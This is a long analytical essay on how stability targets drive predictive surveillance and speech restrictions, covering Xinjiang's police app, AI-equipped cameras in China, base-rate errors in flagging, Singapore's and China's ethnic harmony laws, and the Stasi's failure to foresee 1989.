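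Some people on the opposite side conclude that alignment research should stop. They argue that adults can decide for themselves what to read, and that nobody expects Microsoft to check every Word document for dangerous content. Ball and Hackemann reject this because unaligned models can help criminals and have already been linked to suicides, and because the danger grows as AI systems act with less supervision.

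They recommend that developers disclose how they align their models, that independent researchers build better tests for censorship, and that users have many competing models to choose from. Better tests are the most practical of these, since outsiders can run them without the developer's cooperation, as Liu and colleagues did. Competition helps least in China, where the problem is worst. A user in Guangzhou can switch from Kimi to Doubao, but the companies that make them have to satisfy the same regulator.

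## Predicting who will cause trouble: surveillance before the protest

For more than two decades, China's police have been trying to work out who is likely to cause trouble and deal with those people before they protest. Stability targets give officials a reason to do this, most of all when the target is zero.

An official who has to halve the number of protests can wait to see who turns up, then pay them, threaten them or arrest them. If the target is zero, as it was for petitions in Hebei in 2007, he has already failed by the time anyone turns up, so he has to act while people are still planning or have only a grievance. Many more people have a grievance than protest about it, so the earlier he acts, the more people he has to deal with and the less he knows about what any of them would have done.

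Xi Jinping's "Fengqiao experience" similarly aims to embed the party and its security services so deeply in daily life that no trouble, "however minor or apolitical", can arise, according to Tibetan Review's *China exporting its surveillance state to others to help entrench their power* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report.

The official's calculation is much like that of a chatbot developer who fears the regulator. Let p be the probability that a resident will protest unless someone visits him first, and suppose that a visit always works. If the visit costs the official 1 and a protest costs him L, he should make the visit whenever

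p > 1 / L

The one-vote veto makes L very large, perhaps 1,000. The official should then visit anyone with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of protesting, even though many of these visits will be unnecessary.

People still do much of the surveillance. Beijing tried out grid management in 2004, and the government later extended it to the whole country. Under this system, local governments divide each area into small cells and pay someone to look after each one. Grid workers keep records on residents and check on those the police are interested in, but they also report safety hazards and mediate quarrels between neighbours. The same worker might therefore both help residents and report on them. In *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen describe how the party has merged such grassroots organisations with digital technology. They consider the growth of surveillance and the suppression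 of civil rights the most significant change in Chinese politics and society between late 2012 and 2020.

### The police app in Xinjiang

The most detailed evidence of how such a system works comes from Xinjiang, a region in north-western China where 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. Serious violence there had included riots in the capital, Urumqi, in 2009 and the bombing of a market in the city in 2014. In late 2016 the authorities began a much harsher campaign, officially against terrorism. By credible estimates, they held up to a million people in "political education" camps. A computer system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform helped them decide whom to investigate.

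Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* is based on a November 2017 version of the phone app that officials used to communicate with the platform. Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered the app for the organisation in late 2018. The researchers had no password or access to the servers. They could read many of the app's forms and instructions, but they could not see how the central system worked or count the people it flagged.

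Officials collected data on the street, in the camps and during home visits, for which the government had sent out 200,000 employees. They entered each person's height to the centimetre, blood type, political affiliation, religious practice and activities abroad. In some settings they also had to record whether the person belonged to one of 36 types of people the authorities were watching. The platform added information from cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity records and devices that detect nearby phones and computers.

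It then sent officials alerts about anything that looked irregular, with a form to fill in.

| What triggered the alert | What the official had to find out |
|---|---|
| A household used an unusual amount of electricity | Whether it had new appliances, was renovating, farmed, or had tools with no reasonable domestic use |
| Someone bought petrol for a car registered to another person | The reason for the mismatch |
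| An ID card dropped out of the system | Where its owner was; the options included school, hospital and political education |
| Someone stayed abroad "too long" | Where they had gone, why, and whom they knew there |
| A relative got a new phone number | Why, along with the person's own vehicles, bank accounts and internet tools |

The app also listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many of the virtual private networks that people use to get around censorship. Donating to a mosque, not socialising with neighbours and "often avoiding using the front door" could also count against someone.

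At the end of each form, the official had to say whether the person seemed suspicious and needed further police investigation. Some checkpoints also read the identifying numbers of people's phones without their knowledge. When the platform recognised someone at a checkpoint, it could send officers instructions to collect more information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them immediately.

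Former residents had described the results to Human Rights Watch. One woman's husband disappeared into a camp after the authorities found WhatsApp on his phone, even though she had sent him the receipt to show that the app came preinstalled. A man the organisation calls Alim could move freely for a week after his release from detention, but then an alarm sounded as he entered a shopping mall. The police told him they updated the list every day and that he should keep away from public places.

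The authorities advertised precise targeting of terrorists, but most of what the researchers could see used simple rules, such as "if the driver is not the registered owner, investigate". Rules that flagged strange tools or high electricity use could make sense in a search for bomb-makers, but flagging people for avoiding the front door is much harder to justify. Human Rights Watch concluded that finding genuine terrorists was not a central goal, because many, perhaps most, of the flagged behaviours had no clear connection with terrorism.

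The app also scored officials on how well they carried out their tasks. During the campaign, the authorities also detained officials they thought disloyal, and official documents said that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken". An official therefore had more to fear from wrongly clearing a flagged person than from wrongly passing one on to the police.

### Cameras and language models

Predictive policing went furthest in Xinjiang, but the police have similar ambitions for the rest of China. In 2017 Meng Jianzhu, then the country's security chief, briefed the party's top leaders on using AI to predict threats to social order, as Schwarck (2017) reports in *Behind the Golden Shield*.

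Much of the equipment was not good enough for this. With older cameras, police could search automatically for a person only if they already had a matching picture. Antena 3's *Algoritmul care te vede înainte să te miști*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times investigation, describes newer cameras with built-in language models. An officer can type "a woman wearing a red hat" and get matching footage. The systems also send alerts about crowds, trespassing, erratic driving and people who linger near bridges and may be suicidal. A tender from Yaodu in Sichuan budgeted 900,000 yuan for 175 cameras with software to detect abnormal behaviour.

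The Insider's *FT*, a Russian summary of the same investigation, attributes the upgrade to a wave of attacks on people in public places. In 2024 the minister of public security ordered police to modernise their equipment and move towards "predictive policing". The twelve tenders that the Financial Times examined cost between just under 1 million and about 10 million yuan per district. China spent roughly 300 billion yuan on the first generation of cameras, so adding prediction to the existing network is fairly cheap. Crowd alerts may help police stop a stabbing, but they work just as well for detecting people gathering outside a government office.

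Inventors have more ambitious plans. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) found that private and state institutions across China had proposed versions of the same system over the past year. It would feed an AI model data from cameras, satellites, noise sensors, social media and social-service reports, and warn police as an incident began to develop. Patents describe what inventors hope to sell, and the systems police already have may be quite different.

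The same caution applies to Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells a commercial version of the country's internet filter and has exported it to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. A large collection of its internal documents leaked in September 2025. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) describes how Geedge researchers explored using large language models to combine people's location histories, social ties and browsing records. They aimed to profile "harmful" individuals and anticipate what they might do next, and with whom.

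In the documents from 2024, the latest year covered, the researchers discussed "GPU limitations", meaning a shortage of the chips that run AI models. They turned to knowledge graphs, an older method that stores people, places and the links between them as a network. They also looked for ways to get more out of their A800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export rules. Benson and Goldstein argue that those rules slowed the work and that the US should tighten them again. The timing supports their argument, though the documents can't show how far Geedge would have got with better chips.

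Neither they nor Business Standard, which also reported on the leak, found that anyone had used the predictive system. The newspaper said the system was apparently still at the research stage, but that Chinese police bureaus were racing to use DeepSeek for other kinds of predictive policing. One company's chip shortage in 2024 is therefore weak evidence about what the police can do in late 2026.

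There is better evidence that people working for the Chinese state use language models to compile files on dissidents. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) summarises a disclosure by the American AI company Anthropic that September. Operators apparently aligned with the Chinese government had used its Claude models to write dossiers and "clue reports" on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan organisations and followers of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. Others with links to state security bodies had targeted the organisers of Tiananmen commemorations. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the state is also paying for models that can monitor Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Companies have little commercial reason to build good models for such small groups of speakers.

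*The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a 2026 report by the American research institute RAND, reviewed journals from China's police, paramilitary and state security services, along with planning documents and writings from their training academies. It found that the leadership wants AI platforms to give it a clearer view of a fragmented bureaucracy and allow earlier intervention, without reorganising the bureaucracy. The Ministry of Public Security has gone furthest, profiling the whole population, while other agencies have narrower tools. These sources are good evidence of what the security services want from AI, but weaker evidence of how well it works. RAND also expects that acting pre-emptively will lead the system to flag more people wrongly.

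### How many flags would be right

Even a very accurate system would flag many people by mistake. Suppose a region has 10 million people, of whom 1,000 will try to organise a protest this year. A system that flags 90% of the organisers and 1% of everyone else would flag 900 organisers and about 100,000 other people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
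| Everyone else | 99,990 | 9,899,010 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 100,890 | 9,899,110 | 10,000,000 |

A salesman could truthfully say that the system is right about 99% of the population. But only 900 of the 100,890 people it flags are organisers, or one in 112, because organisers are so rare. It flags 90% of the 1,000 organisers, but it also flags 1% of the nearly 10 million other people. For half the flags to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 11,000 of those other people.

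A second check would help a lot if it were independent of the first. If investigators were as accurate as the software and made different mistakes, they would confirm 810 organisers and about 1,000 other people, so 45% of the remaining suspects would be organisers. In Xinjiang, the officials who did the checking had seen the platform's alert and had good reason not to contradict it.

Whether one correct flag in 112 is good enough depends on what the government does to the other 111 people. If it detained everyone on the list, it would lock up almost 100,000 people who were not going to organise anything. If it only sent officers to talk to everyone on the list, and each visit took two hours, about 100 full-time officers could finish in a year, and they would reach 90% of the organisers. The official with an L of 1,000 would want all of those visits, since a flagged person's chance of being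 an organiser is almost 1%, well above his threshold of 0.1%. He may benefit from the wrong flags too, because people who are visited for no reason are likely to be more careful about what they say.

The police would also find it hard to learn from these mistakes. In one of the patents that China Media Project describes, the system reviews its recordings after it misses an incident, so that it can do better next time. Wrongly flagging a person leaves no such evidence. If he stays at home after a visit, the police can't tell whether they stopped a protest or he would have stayed at home anyway. To find out, they would have to leave some flagged people alone and see what happened, which no official with a target of zero would want to do.

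### Facial recognition and later protests

A surveillance system can reduce protest even if it is wrong about most individuals. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether Chinese authorities buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether unrest falls afterwards. They used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They matched these with almost 3 million government contracts, including about 28,000 between security agencies and facial recognition companies.

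When a prefecture had more unrest than usual, its security agencies bought more facial recognition in the next quarter. A rise of one standard deviation in unrest (about 18 events) was followed by a rise of 0.2 standard deviations in purchases (roughly 0.7 of a contract). Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that the agencies were reacting to it.

The researchers used local weather to check this. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm in a city can affect whether people protest there too, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. Unrest that resulted from such differences in weather increased purchases even more, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

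It is hard to tell whether police purchases of facial recognition reduced unrest, because the places that buy the most tend to have the most trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that usually brings unrest, and tested whether it brought less where the police already had more facial recognition. An extra standard deviation of past purchases reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, and by half or more where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no difference. Facial recognition bought by public bodies such as banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect either, so the result probably does not just reflect modern, well-run places having fewer protests.

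Even if the weather is random, prefectures do not buy facial recognition at random, and one that buys it may be getting tougher in other ways too. Neither police hiring nor the career prospects of city leaders explained the result, but the researchers could not measure everything that a worried government might do. The estimate of a quarter is also imprecise, and in two of its four versions it meets only a loose standard of statistical significance.

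The study uses an unusually broad measure of unrest that counts demands and threats as well as protests, so some of the fall may reflect people no longer asking for things. It does not measure grievances. Facial recognition can identify who attended a demonstration about stolen land but cannot return the land, so fear is a more likely explanation for the fall than redress.

The purchases also helped the companies that made the software. In the two years after winning their first contract of this kind from a place with recent unrest, they produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have and became three times as likely to start exporting.

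### More arrests, less welfare

If the police can find the likely organisers, a government may have less reason to please everyone else. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that authoritarian rulers struggle to tell committed opponents from people who are merely dissatisfied, so they spend money on welfare and public services for everybody to keep the dissatisfied from joining the committed. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper.

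Xu tested this on about 2,860 Chinese counties, using the gradual construction of the Golden Shield, a national police surveillance project. Its first stage linked population databases to ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés and ticket offices. When a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system notified the police in his home town, who sent officers to stop him before he left. Previously, local governments stationed interceptors in Beijing to stop petitioners there.

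About 40 prefectures finished this stage by 2005, while some 280 took longer. Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups up to 2007. Spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose between 3.6% and 11.6% more in the counties with the finished system, depending on the method. Their spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly, and education spending showed no clear difference. The shortfall in welfare and agriculture was about 60% larger than the extra spending on security, so these counties were not simply moving money from welfare to the police.

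The second stage added street cameras, which were working in 660 pilot counties and districts by 2012. For this stage, Xu counted arrests, using 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017 from a US congressional commission's database of political prisoners. The pilot counties detained about 0.1 more political prisoners per county each year than the others. This is a large increase relative to the average of 0.13, but it amounts to about one extra prisoner per county every ten years. The result held when Xu left out Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing.

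The evidence on spending is weaker than the evidence on arrests. Xu identified the 40 early prefectures from awards the ministry gave their police for excellent work on the project. Budgets for such keen forces might have grown anyway, although spending in the two groups had followed similar trends before 2005. The data also cover only two years after 2005. For the camera stage, Xu measured public goods partly by farm output. Hospital beds grew 2.4% less in the pilot counties and grain output 4.7% less, but the numbers of school pupils and welfare centres showed no clear change. Grain output could lag because growing towns had built on farmland.

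By 2017 the pilot counties were detaining no more people than the other counties. Xu suggests that the pilot counties may already have arrested most of their dissidents, or that people had learned to hide from the cameras, but could not test either explanation.

### What surveillance can tell a ruler

Leaders in democracies learn what people think from free speech, a critical press and elections. Authoritarian rulers lack these sources, but Xu argues that digital surveillance largely makes up for this by revealing what individuals really feel without their having to say it in public. On this view, a government could stop dissent and still learn what the dissenters would have told it. It would also need far fewer informers than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police.

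This is probably right for some kinds of information. It is much harder for a county official to invent a phone's location than to report falsely that all is well. RAND also found Chinese sources describing platforms that detect corruption, so surveillance can reveal some of what local officials want to hide.

But RAND found that local officials still have strong incentives to manipulate data, for much the same reason that J. Prefecture's propaganda department kept complaints from the province. They still handle much of the data that goes into these systems. In Xinjiang, the platform could detect a rise in electricity use by itself, but an official chose the explanation from a menu, and his superiors scored him on finishing the task. Elsewhere, an official who has taken a family's land may also be the person who records why the family is angry.

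Data that nobody has falsified may also leave out the reasons for a complaint. A ticket purchase shows that a farmer is going to Beijing, but not whether he got a fair price for his land or who kept the difference. He would have explained both at the petition office if the police had let him travel. Critics also correct each other's mistakes and the government's, while people in Xinjiang had no formal way to find out what the platform held about them or dispute it.

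Xu accepts that arrests based on surveillance might lead people to hide their views more carefully, which would leave the government worse informed in the long run. He argues that rulers can avoid this by keeping repression mild and hard to see. This is difficult under a target of zero, which requires officials to visit many people who have done nothing.

In Solomon Islands, many people objected when they learned that Chinese police advisers had proposed collecting biometric data as part of a Fengqiao pilot. Celsus Talifilu, a prominent political figure, wrote on his blog that the model itself threatened social harmony and the custom of letting village chiefs settle disputes. According to Tibetan Review, the authorities suspended the pilot without collecting anyone's data.

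## Laws that protect harmony: Singapore's harmony acts and China's ethnic unity law

Stability targets mostly protect governments from their own citizens. Laws against stirring up hatred between ethnic groups are also meant to protect citizens from each other, which is much closer to the danger Hobbes had in mind. Singapore offers the best case for making this kind of harmony a legal goal. It has had deadly race riots, its government tries to address the causes of racial tension as well as hostile speech, and its ministers have rarely used their strongest powers. China's Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress, in force since July 2026, uses much of the same vocabulary but requires far more of the people it covers.

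### The riots of 1964

On 21 July 1964, about 20,000 Malays in Singapore were celebrating the Prophet Muhammad's birthday when someone threw a bottle into the crowd. A quarrel with Chinese bystanders turned violent, and the fighting spread across the island. The situation took 17 days to settle, and by then 23 people had died and more than 400 had been injured. Riots broke out again on 2 September after a Malay trishaw driver was killed, and another 13 people died. Singapore was then part of Malaysia, and its leaders were arguing with the federal government over whether all races should have equal status. Singapore became a separate country the following year.

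K. Shanmugam, then the minister for home affairs and law, drew on this history to justify a new law on race. In *Second Reading of the Maintenance of Racial Harmony Bill* (2025), he told Parliament that nothing was "natural" about Singapore's racial harmony and that the government had to keep working at it.

### How a restraining order works

Under Singapore's Maintenance of Religious Harmony Act of 1990, the minister can issue a restraining order against someone who stirs up hostility between religious groups. Amendments in 2019 made these orders take effect immediately. The Maintenance of Racial Harmony Act, which Parliament passed in February 2025, extends the same system to race. The act came into force on 15 September 2026, as The Straits Times reported in *Law to safeguard social cohesion to take effect on Sept 15*.

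The Parliament of Singapore's *Maintenance of Racial Harmony Bill* (2025) lets the minister restrict what a person says or publishes if he is "satisfied" that the person has caused, or is likely to cause, feelings of enmity, hatred, ill-will or hostility between races. He does not have to warn the person first. He can forbid them to address the public on a particular subject or share particular material, and make them try to remove what they have already published. He can also stop them writing for or editing a publication, or sitting on its editorial board. Anyone who disobeys faces a fine of up to S$10,000, two years in prison or both, with heavier penalties for a second offence.

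The person has 14 days to submit an objection to the Presidential Council for Racial and Religious Harmony. The council has 12 members, including religious leaders, with a retired Supreme Court judge as chair. It must make a recommendation within 44 days of the order. The cabinet then advises the president, and the order lapses if he does not confirm it within 30 days of the recommendation. An unconfirmed order could therefore silence someone for up to 74 days. A confirmed order lasts up to two years, and the minister must review it at least once a year. He can extend it any number of times, by up to two years each time, but each extension must go through the same steps with the council and the president.

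The president must follow the cabinet's advice unless it conflicts with the council's recommendation, so the president can overrule the government on an order only if the council objects to it. The council meets in private, and no court may question the outcome. The opposition Workers' Party supported the bill, but seven of its members voted against the constitutional change that gave the president this role. They thought Parliament and the public were enough of a check on the minister.

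### Powers that no minister had used

In the almost 35 years to February 2025, no minister issued an order under the religious harmony act. Sun Xueling, a junior minister, presented this as a sign of the government's care in *Second Reading of the Maintenance of Racial Harmony Bill* (Sun, 2025). But she also argued that the mere existence of the powers deters people from disrupting harmony.

As an example, Shanmugam told Parliament about a preacher who had made disparaging remarks about Buddhism and Taoism on YouTube. Officials had "a chat" with him, and he withdrew the remarks and made a new video. The minister said the government might have had to issue an order if the preacher had disagreed.

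This was a mild way to deal with an offensive video, and surely better than a prosecution. But because officials can handle cases with a chat, the number of orders is a poor measure of how much speech the law prevents, just as a low petition count doesn't show that few people have grievances. The government has to publish formal orders, and the council reviews them. Nobody outside the ministry reviews a chat, so outsiders can't tell whether officials have these conversations only with bigots or also with critics.

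### The case for acting early

Singapore's government argues that it can't wait for a crime and a trial, because violence between groups is hard to reverse. Deaths are permanent and trust between neighbours who have fought each other returns slowly, whereas a minister can withdraw a mistaken order. Shanmugam pointed to Britain in July 2024, when three girls died in a knife attack. By mid-afternoon that day, posts on X had mentioned a false name for the attacker more than 30,000 times. Riots followed, and police had arrested over 1,200 people by September.

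This argument is strong when a false rumour is spreading and a crowd is forming, but it is harder to know where it should stop. If a riot does 1,000 times as much harm as silencing one harmless person, the minister following the cautious chatbot developer's rule would silence anyone with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting one off.

Singapore's ministers have not gone that far, but critics worry about what would stop a less careful minister. Hazel Poa, an opposition politician, asked whether such a minister could repeatedly extend an order to keep a journalist out of work. Shanmugam replied that this would be an abuse of power, which the council and the president could prevent, but added that whether the system works ultimately depends on the integrity of the people in it.

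### Housing, schools and making amends

Singapore promotes harmony mostly through policies other than restraining speech. Public housing quotas keep every estate racially mixed, which helps keep schools mixed. The constitution treats Malay, Chinese, Tamil and English as equal official languages, even though three-quarters of the population was Chinese at independence and some Chinese organisations had wanted Chinese to be the only one. The electoral system guarantees minorities seats in Parliament, and a recent law forbids racial discrimination at work.

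Shanmugam defended the quotas by citing a British government study of the 2001 riots, which found that segregated housing had contributed to them by letting white and minority communities live "parallel lives". But when a block has reached its limit for Chinese residents, a Malay or Indian owner there can't sell to a Chinese buyer and may have to accept a lower price.

The 2025 act also introduces a reconciliation programme for less serious racial offences. An offender can volunteer with the community he insulted and take part in guided discussions with the people he hurt. The programme is optional, but prosecutors may consider whether he completed it when deciding whether to charge him.

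In a 2024 survey of about 4,000 residents by the Institute of Policy Studies and OnePeople.sg, a group that promotes racial harmony, 65.4% rated racial and religious harmony as high or very high, up from 57.1% in 2018–19. Trust between races had also risen, but minorities still reported more discrimination at work. Police recorded 10 race-related cases in 2019, 36 in 2020 and 24 in 2021, then between 7 and 10 a year until 2024.

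None of this shows how much the harmony acts contributed to the calm. Singapore's last major race riots were in 1969. The housing quotas began in 1989 and the first harmony act followed in 1990, so neither can explain the first two decades of calm. Older security laws and rapid economic growth are plausible explanations, and both continued after 1990.

It is also unclear how freely Singaporeans talk about race. The figures in the ministers' speeches cover how people rate race relations, what they have seen online and which laws they support, but not whether they have kept quiet for fear of trouble. Minorities' reports of discrimination suggest that many people will tell a survey interviewer about a grievance, but they may be much less willing to post about it under their own names.

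### When the complaint is about racism

Some members of Parliament feared that the bill would discourage honest discussion of race, immigration or the war in Gaza. Shanmugam answered that it hardly changed which speech was criminal, and probably narrowed the range. The bill replaced the old offence of wounding someone's "racial feelings" with one of insulting, vilifying, denigrating, threatening or abusing them because of their race. He did not believe the slogan "Free Palestine Now" would be an offence. He would not say whether "From the River to the Sea" would be one, though the police had said it might be.

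Prosecutors had already used the old law against people who complained about racism. In 2023 a court sentenced the rapper Subhas Nair to six weeks in jail for attempting to promote ill will between racial and religious groups. One charge was for a video that crudely insulted Chinese people while responding to an advertisement in which a Chinese actor had darkened his skin. But he had also written posts complaining that Chinese people who did wrong got more lenient treatment than minorities.

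The new act gives people in his position a defence that the old offence lacked. They can argue that they were pointing out a cause of racial hostility in good faith to have it removed. They have to prove this themselves, and crude insults would make that harder.

However, the defence applies only to criminal charges. The section on restraining orders has no equivalent, and the minister need not show that the speaker intended or foresaw any hostility. An accurate report that landlords are turning away Indian tenants could easily make Indians angry with Chinese landlords, or the reverse. Sun assured Parliament that the orders were not meant to silence legitimate opinions on race and that good-faith discussion would remain part of politics. But the section's wording gives a tenant with such a complaint little protection, so she has to rely on the minister's judgement. The deterrent effect that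 ministers value can discourage her complaint as well as bigoted speech.

### China's ethnic unity law

China's government could also point to violence, including the deadly riots in Xinjiang. Its legislature adopted the ethnic unity law in March 2026 by 2,756 votes to three, with three abstentions (Dang 2026, *China*). *Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress* (Wei 2026) shows the final text beside two earlier drafts.

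Parts of China's ethnic unity law could appear in a Singaporean statute. Article 5 bans discrimination against any ethnic group, and Article 59 provides for action against employers and shops that discriminate. Article 31 prohibits spreading ethnic hatred online. One chapter covers roads, jobs, schools and health care in minority regions, where poverty and poor services are real grievances.

Other articles set out what people should think and teach their children:

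| Article | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 15 | Schools use Mandarin as their basic language of teaching, and public signs in two languages give it the more prominent place |
| 20 | Parents teach their children to love the Communist Party and the Chinese nation, and do not teach them ideas that harm ethnic unity |
| 23 | Local governments use housing and other policies to promote the integration of ethnic groups |
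| 52 | Governments look for risks in ethnic affairs and give early warning of them |
| 57 | Officials face discipline if they fail to stop breaches of the law and this has harmful results |
| 63 | People and organisations outside mainland China are legally liable if they undermine ethnic unity |

Ynetnews' *China’s new unity law turns minority identity into a legal threat* reports that Chinese officials say Mandarin helps minority children find work. This is the most practical argument for the law, and they are right that a young Uyghur or Tibetan who speaks little Mandarin has few choices in the Chinese job market. But schools could teach children good Mandarin while teaching other subjects in their own language. Article 15 promises to respect and protect the learning and use of minority languages, though it leaves them a secondary place at school.

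United Nations human rights experts warned that the law could seriously affect minorities' autonomy in language, culture and religion, and were concerned that China might use it to repress people abroad (McCarthy, 2026, *China tells its ethnic minorities to integrate or face consequences*). China's embassy in Washington told Radio Free Asia that Article 63 is aimed at unlawful acts that incite separatism and is meant to protect "ethnic harmony, social stability, and national security" (*Explained*, 2026). Singapore's racial offences also cover conduct abroad, so liability overseas is not unusual in itself. The greater worry is that an exile or a foreign scholar can't tell from the Chinese law what would count as undermining unity.

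### AI in enforcement

Article 31 of the law mentions AI as one of the technologies the state supports for exchanges between ethnic groups. The same article requires internet companies to delete prohibited posts, keep records of them and report them to the authorities. Major Chinese platforms already use AI to find and remove banned content, so they will probably use it to comply with this article too.

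Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *The Role of AI in Enforcing China’s Ethnic Unity Law*, note that this duty is not new. Chinese law has banned ethnic hatred and discrimination online since 2017, and platforms have had to police content that "undermines ethnic unity" since 2020. They also expect AI to learn minority languages well enough to monitor them and to produce material that promotes unity. Their claim that only AI could enforce such a broad law is an inference from its scale. The link they draw between AI and Article 52 is also an inference, since the article orders early warning without specifying how officials should provide it.

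Lopez and Ottinger's tests suggest that the technology falls short of the law's aims. The models they tested still wrote hate speech when asked in languages such as Kazakh and Mongolian. This is a gap in protection for minorities as well as in censorship. The gap may close, since the state is funding models that can monitor minority languages, but they found that this progress had not reached the commercial models people use.

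### The two laws compared

| | Singapore | China |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as harm | Causing hostility between races, or abusing or ridiculing people because of their race | "Undermining ethnic unity" or "creating ethnic division", which the law does not define |
| Who can challenge a decision | The council and the president review restraining orders, and courts try criminal charges | The law sets up no review of its own, so people have to use the ordinary procedures against officials |
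| Whether minorities may complain | Yes, with a good-faith defence against criminal charges but not against orders | Yes, about discrimination, but criticism of the unity policy itself is risky |
| Whether difference counts as conflict | No, the state recognises four equal official languages | Partly, since the state must respect difference but keep increasing what the groups share |

Singapore's definition of harm is broad because it includes feelings of ill-will, which fall far short of violence. China's is much broader, and Article 57 makes it more dangerous because an official who overlooks a Tibetan poem can face discipline if his superiors later consider it divisive. In theory, he could also get into trouble for performing his duties "incorrectly" if he punished a harmless poem. But the only mistake the article describes is failing to stop offences, so, like the developers of Chinese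 chatbots, he is safer if he forbids too much.

Singapore's law gives people less right to challenge a decision than China's does. A Chinese citizen whom the police fine for undermining unity can try to sue them, while a Singaporean under a restraining order can't challenge it in court. In practice, the Chinese right offers little protection in political cases because party committees oversee the courts. Singapore's council may prove more independent than those courts, but it has yet to review an order.

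The International Campaign for Tibet's *New PRC Ethnic Unity and Progress Law enforces assimilation of Tibetans* strongly criticises the Chinese law, but notes that the law refers to a right to criticise discriminatory practices. Article 54 lets citizens report both acts that harm unity and officials who neglect their duty to promote it. A Tibetan can therefore complain if an employer turns him away because of his ethnicity. But if he complains that his daughter's school no longer teaches in Tibetan, he is objecting to the policy that officials have a duty to promote, and they may treat his complaint as harmful to unity. In 2020 the authorities put down protests by Mongols in northern China over a similar change in their schools.

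Both governments want ethnic groups to live side by side, and Singapore's housing quotas are more intrusive than anything Article 23 spells out. But Singapore's government does not expect a Malay family to become less Malay when it moves in next to a Chinese one. Shanmugam said the country aims to make one people from many "without erasing multiplicity", which is close to the Confucian idea of harmony without sameness. James Leibold, a scholar of China's ethnic policy at La Trobe University, told McCarthy that the Chinese law accepts minority identity only when it is subordinate to a Chinese identity that the party defines. A Tibetan mother may have broken Article 20 if she teaches her son that he is Tibetan first and Chinese second, even though she has not insulted or threatened anyone.

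## East Germany in 1989: a calm country that collapsed

In June 1953, about 500,000 people joined a revolt against East Germany's communist government, and Soviet troops crushed it. The country then went 36 years without a mass demonstration, which would have looked like a great success by the standards of China's petition rankings. On 25 September 1989, people in Leipzig began to march every Monday. The Berlin Wall opened less than seven weeks later, and within another year East Germany had ceased to exist, as Lohmann recounts in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997).

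### The Stasi and quiet disruption

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, in a country of some 16 million people. It also had around 189,000 informers, according to Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of Stasi files, though some historians consider that figure too high. Together, employees and informers made up about one in 60 residents. The informers reported on everything from private remarks to organised politics.

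Almost 1,500 of the Stasi's full-time officers worked for Main Department XX and its district branches, which watched the churches, the arts and the opposition. On 1 June 1989 the Stasi estimated that the whole opposition had about 160 groups with 2,500 members (*Stasi Report on the Size and Structure of the East German Opposition*, available in English from German History in Documents and Images). The department and its branches had about three officers for every five known members, although the officers had other work too.

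The Stasi still arrested people, but from the 1970s it increasingly relied on *Zersetzung*, or "decomposition". A 1976 directive required officers to ruin people's reputations with rumours that mixed truth and lies, arrange failures in their careers and turn the members of a group against each other. Officers forged letters, and sometimes broke into a flat just to move things around. Victims could rarely prove that anything had happened, and the government, which wanted good relations with the West, had fewer political prisoners to explain.

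Zersetzung also made it harder for critics to find each other, because anyone who suspected a friend of informing would be careful about what they said. But according to the June report, efforts to reduce the number of groups had failed, since new ones replaced those that broke up. People had founded at least 23 in 1988 alone.

### What the leadership heard

In its June report, the Stasi counted the opposition groups carefully but explained them badly. It blamed Western governments and journalists for the groups, and described a "hard core" of about 60 people as fanatics who craved recognition. It also left sympathisers out of the total. Less than four months later, twice as many people marched in Leipzig on one evening as the Stasi had counted in the whole opposition.

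After the 1953 revolt, the party set up a system of secret reports so that unrest would not surprise it again. Münkel (2024), in *Herbst ’89 im Blick der Stasi*, traces who received them. The Stasi's central evaluation group wrote 239 reports on domestic affairs for the country's leaders in 1989. Erich Honecker, the party leader, received 50 before his colleagues removed him on 18 October. His handwritten marks show that he saw them, but not whether he believed them. The 1989 minutes of the Politburo, the party's top committee, refer directly to only one report, on the opposition's plans for the local elections in May. Honecker may have learned more from the Stasi's head, Erich Mielke, who also briefed him in private.

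The reports focused more on the people who complained than on their complaints. In the main series, 57 reports dealt with the opposition and 35 with the churches, but only six with economic problems and four with the environment. The Stasi wrote a separate series on the public mood, which went mainly to its own senior officials until October.

Münkel nevertheless concludes that the Stasi was very well informed at every stage. On 11 September it reported that party members could hardly be told apart from everyone else. On 6 November it told Honecker's successor, Egon Krenz, that the old leadership had finally lost the people's trust, but by then hundreds of thousands of people were saying so in the streets. According to Stasi-Mediathek, the leaders had still believed that summer that their country was an island of stability while Poland, Hungary and the Soviet Union were in turmoil.

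Officials had also made elections an unreliable source of information. In the May elections, voters could only accept or reject a single list of candidates, and the government announced that 98.85% had accepted it. Activists who watched the count at hundreds of polling stations found that about 10% of voters had rejected the list and about 10% of the electorate had not voted.

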